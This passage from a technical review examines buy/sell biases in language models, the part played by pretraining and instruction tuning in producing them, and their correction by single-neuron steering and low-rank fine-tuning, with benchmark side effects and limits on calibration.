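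This suggests that pretraining matters most for the overall pattern, but a single bias may not follow it. In OLMo's original versions, the preference for guaranteed outcomes over likely ones fell from 0.00 in the base model to −0.13 after instruction training, on a scale from −1 to +1. In T5 it rose from 0.09 to 0.17. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a latent bias and later training affects how it shows up. If so, a tilt can come from more than one stage.

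Before these comparisons existed, researchers already suspected that training makes models optimistic. *The Futures Too Bright* (Liu and Kirshner, 2024) found that GPT-4 was too optimistic when it forecast outcomes for individual people. The optimism shrank when the same task and data were presented as being about something other than a person, whereas a fixed tilt would have affected both versions equally. Liu and Kirshner attribute part of the effect to the model's ability to build a positive story from descriptive information. Post-training that rewards encouraging answers could produce this effect, but so could pretraining on text in which people describe each other kindly. Their experiment varied the task but not the training, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

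### Adjusting a single neuron

Park and colleagues changed the tilt without knowing where it came from. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-8B. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activity, for every token. Park and colleagues looked for one neuron whose activity they could raise or lower to make the model more bullish or bearish. They did this separately for each of their five models:

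1. They estimated how much a small change in each neuron's activity would shift the model's preference for "buy" over "sell", and kept the most influential neurons as candidates.
2. They split the companies into two groups. In the first group, they added a constant, Δ, to a candidate's activity at every token and ran the balanced-evidence test. Repeating this with different constants gave a curve of π against Δ, from which they read the constant needed for each target score.
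3. They applied those constants to the second group, measured how far π landed from each target, and chose the neuron with the smallest typical error.
4. They used all the companies to find the constant that brought π to zero.

The influence in the first step is a derivative:

influence = | average over companies of Σ ∂(z_buy − z_sell)/∂x |

Here x is the neuron's activity at one token, the sum runs over all tokens, and z_buy and z_sell are the model's raw scores for the two answers. The adjustment replaces x with x + Δ and leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged.

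In all five models, π moved steadily in one direction as Δ increased over the tested range. Four models could be pushed nearly all the way from always selling to always buying, while DeepSeek-R1-14B only reached scores between about −0.82 and +0.62. Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B were already close to zero, so they needed no adjustment. The table shows the other three models before and after calibration, including the switching point and slope from the test with unequal evidence.

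| Model | Δ | π | Switching point | Slope | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −11.44 | +0.575 → −0.010 | −0.346 → +0.019 | 1.81 → 1.98 | 29.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | −4.43 | +0.623 → −0.026 | −0.317 → +0.036 | 2.08 → 1.99 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +3.55 | +0.095 → +0.010 | −0.043 → +0.001 | 1.56 → 1.59 | 21.1% |

The slopes changed by less than 10%, so the models still responded to the evidence about as strongly as before. This shows that π fell because the switching point moved, not because the models had stopped responding to the news. This check was missing for the prompts.

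Qwen3-8B's share of "buy" answers fell by about 29 percentage points, and 29.6% of its answers changed (last column), so nearly every change was from "buy" to "sell". DeepSeek had a small tilt, and its share fell by only about 4 points, but 21.1% of its answers changed. Roughly 13% must have gone from "buy" to "sell" and 8% the other way, so most of the changes offset each other. DeepSeek writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a slight disturbance can change that reasoning. In one example about Exxon Mobil, the two versions were identical for 831 characters before they diverged.

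The adjustment also changed the stated reasons. Qwen3-8B's answer on the mixed news about Boeing went from "buy" to "sell", and its new reason was that the damage to cash flow and efficiency outweighed the positive factors. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model reached its decision by weighing the facts that way.

### Side effects

Park and colleagues ran seven benchmarks on each model at three settings (π of −0.3, 0 and +0.3) and compared the scores with those of the unadjusted model. They report a maximum change of 1.60 percentage points, but that figure comes from a summary of the worst result for each model and benchmark. It is the largest fall in the full results, for Qwen3-8B on classifying the sentiment of financial news. The largest change was a 4.04-point rise for the same model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. No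 fall was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Of the 105 comparisons, 14 could not show any change because they compared the unadjusted Gemma and Mistral models with themselves.

The rise in TruthfulQA scores looks like more than noise. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 1.59 points at the most bullish setting, 2.57 at neutral and 4.04 at the most bearish. Llama-4-Scout's rose in the same order, by 0.61, 0.98 and 1.22 points. Perhaps these neurons affect how readily the model accepts any appealing claim. The pattern doesn't appear in the other three models, but it is a reason to doubt that the adjustment affects only investment decisions.

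### Several neurons work

In Qwen3-8B, four neurons in three layers could each move π across its whole range, with typical errors of 0.038 to 0.079, and a fifth covered most of the range. Being able to move π with one neuron therefore doesn't mean that the tilt is stored in that neuron.

Changing one neuron also affects more than that neuron, because the next step in the layer spreads the change across the token's whole internal representation. Park and colleagues also tested two established steering methods that alter thousands of activity values per token. Both methods also moved π steadily in all five models, but one caused four statistically significant falls on the benchmarks and the other caused two, whereas changing the single neuron caused none. There are evidently many ways to push a model toward buying or selling. To find out whether a particular neuron causes the tilt, a researcher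 could hold its activity at a typical value and see whether the tilt disappears.

Adding a single constant brought the tilt in Qwen3-8B close to zero, while a disclosure in the prompt did little to change it. How hard a tilt is to change by prompt is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to change by other means. The comparison somewhat favors the constant, though, because Park and colleagues tuned it for each model on the balanced-evidence test itself, while each kind of prompt had essentially one wording for all models. Trying fifty wordings per model and keeping the best might also bring the tilt close to zero.

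### Fine-tuning on better forecasts

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, changes the weights themselves. Gao and colleagues used it to reduce extrapolation in Qwen3-32B with a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If a layer normally turns an input x into W₀x, the modified layer computes:

output = W₀x + BAx

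A and B are small matrices that usually contain less than 1% as many numbers as the full model. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

Gao and colleagues needed correct answers for training. For the artificial series, the best forecast is the latest number times the fixed share of each number that carries over to the next, and they generated about 30,000 examples with such answers. Nobody knows the best forecast for real stocks, so they used the returns that followed as the correct answers. They trained on stock data from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested on 2016 to 2024.

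| | Before | After | Correct or actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction, share of 0 | 0.456 | 0.073 | 0 |
| Overreaction, share of 1 | 0.260 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Weight on the latest month's return | 0.394 | −0.120 | −0.048 |
| Average forecast of next month's return | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

Fine-tuning removed far more of the overreaction than either prompt had, and what remained was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The stock forecasts went from extrapolating past returns to expecting a reversal. The expected reversal was somewhat too strong, since the forecasts' weight of −0.120 lies just outside the rough 95% range for the actual weight, −0.10 to 0.00. The forecasts also became slightly useful, because stocks with higher forecasts now tended to have higher returns than the others, whereas they had tended to have lower returns before the training.

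The original model's average forecast matched the average return, but the fine-tuned model's was 1.8 percentage points a month too high (last row of the table). At least a quarter of the forecasts were −2% or lower before the training, and at least three-quarters were +1% or higher after it. The training corrected how the forecasts responded to past returns but introduced a bullish tilt. Gao and colleagues' main regression can't detect such a shift in the average.

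Something similar happened with the artificial series. When past values didn't help predict future ones, the correct forecast was always zero. The forecasts for one step ahead improved, with their standard deviation falling from 18.9 to 4.0, but the average forecast for two steps ahead moved further from zero, from 3.0 to 6.0.

Further training can reduce a directional lean if the examples call for it, as Guo and colleagues' training on past stock forecasts did. To correct a fixed tilt, a researcher would need to train the model on examples that properly represent both rises and falls, then compare its average forecast with the average outcome. A successful correction still wouldn't show where the tilt came from, because further training can change a model's behavior regardless of what caused it.

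### What each method requires

Adjusting a neuron requires access to the model's internal activity while it runs. In practice, this limits the method to models with downloadable weights and to companies that run their own models. Fine-tuning is sometimes possible without that access. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not published. Fine-tuning can also be cheap; Gao and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars. But it trains the model toward one target, so a user who wants a different lean has to train it again, whereas a user adjusting the neuron only has to change a number.

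The neutral setting depends on the task, however. Park and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B research companies by writing search queries, choosing passages from an earnings call and writing a memo. The neutral setting for that task was −34.42, three times as large as the −11.44 in the balanced test. Reusing −11.44 would probably have left the model bullish. Changing the model or the software that runs it may also require a new calibration.

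This experiment also shows an advantage of making the adjustment inside the model rather than correcting its final answer. The recalibrated adjustment increased the emphasis on bad news by 88% in the search queries and 41% in the passages the model chose to open. Changing the cut-off for a "buy" answer wouldn't have affected either, because the model would already have collected mostly good news by then.

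None of these methods determines what the target should be. A π of zero is neutral only if the invented reasons to buy and to sell are equally persuasive. π is also an average across companies, and Park and colleagues' adjustment doesn't target preferences for particular companies or industries. A model with a score of zero could therefore still favour buying technology shares and selling food producers.
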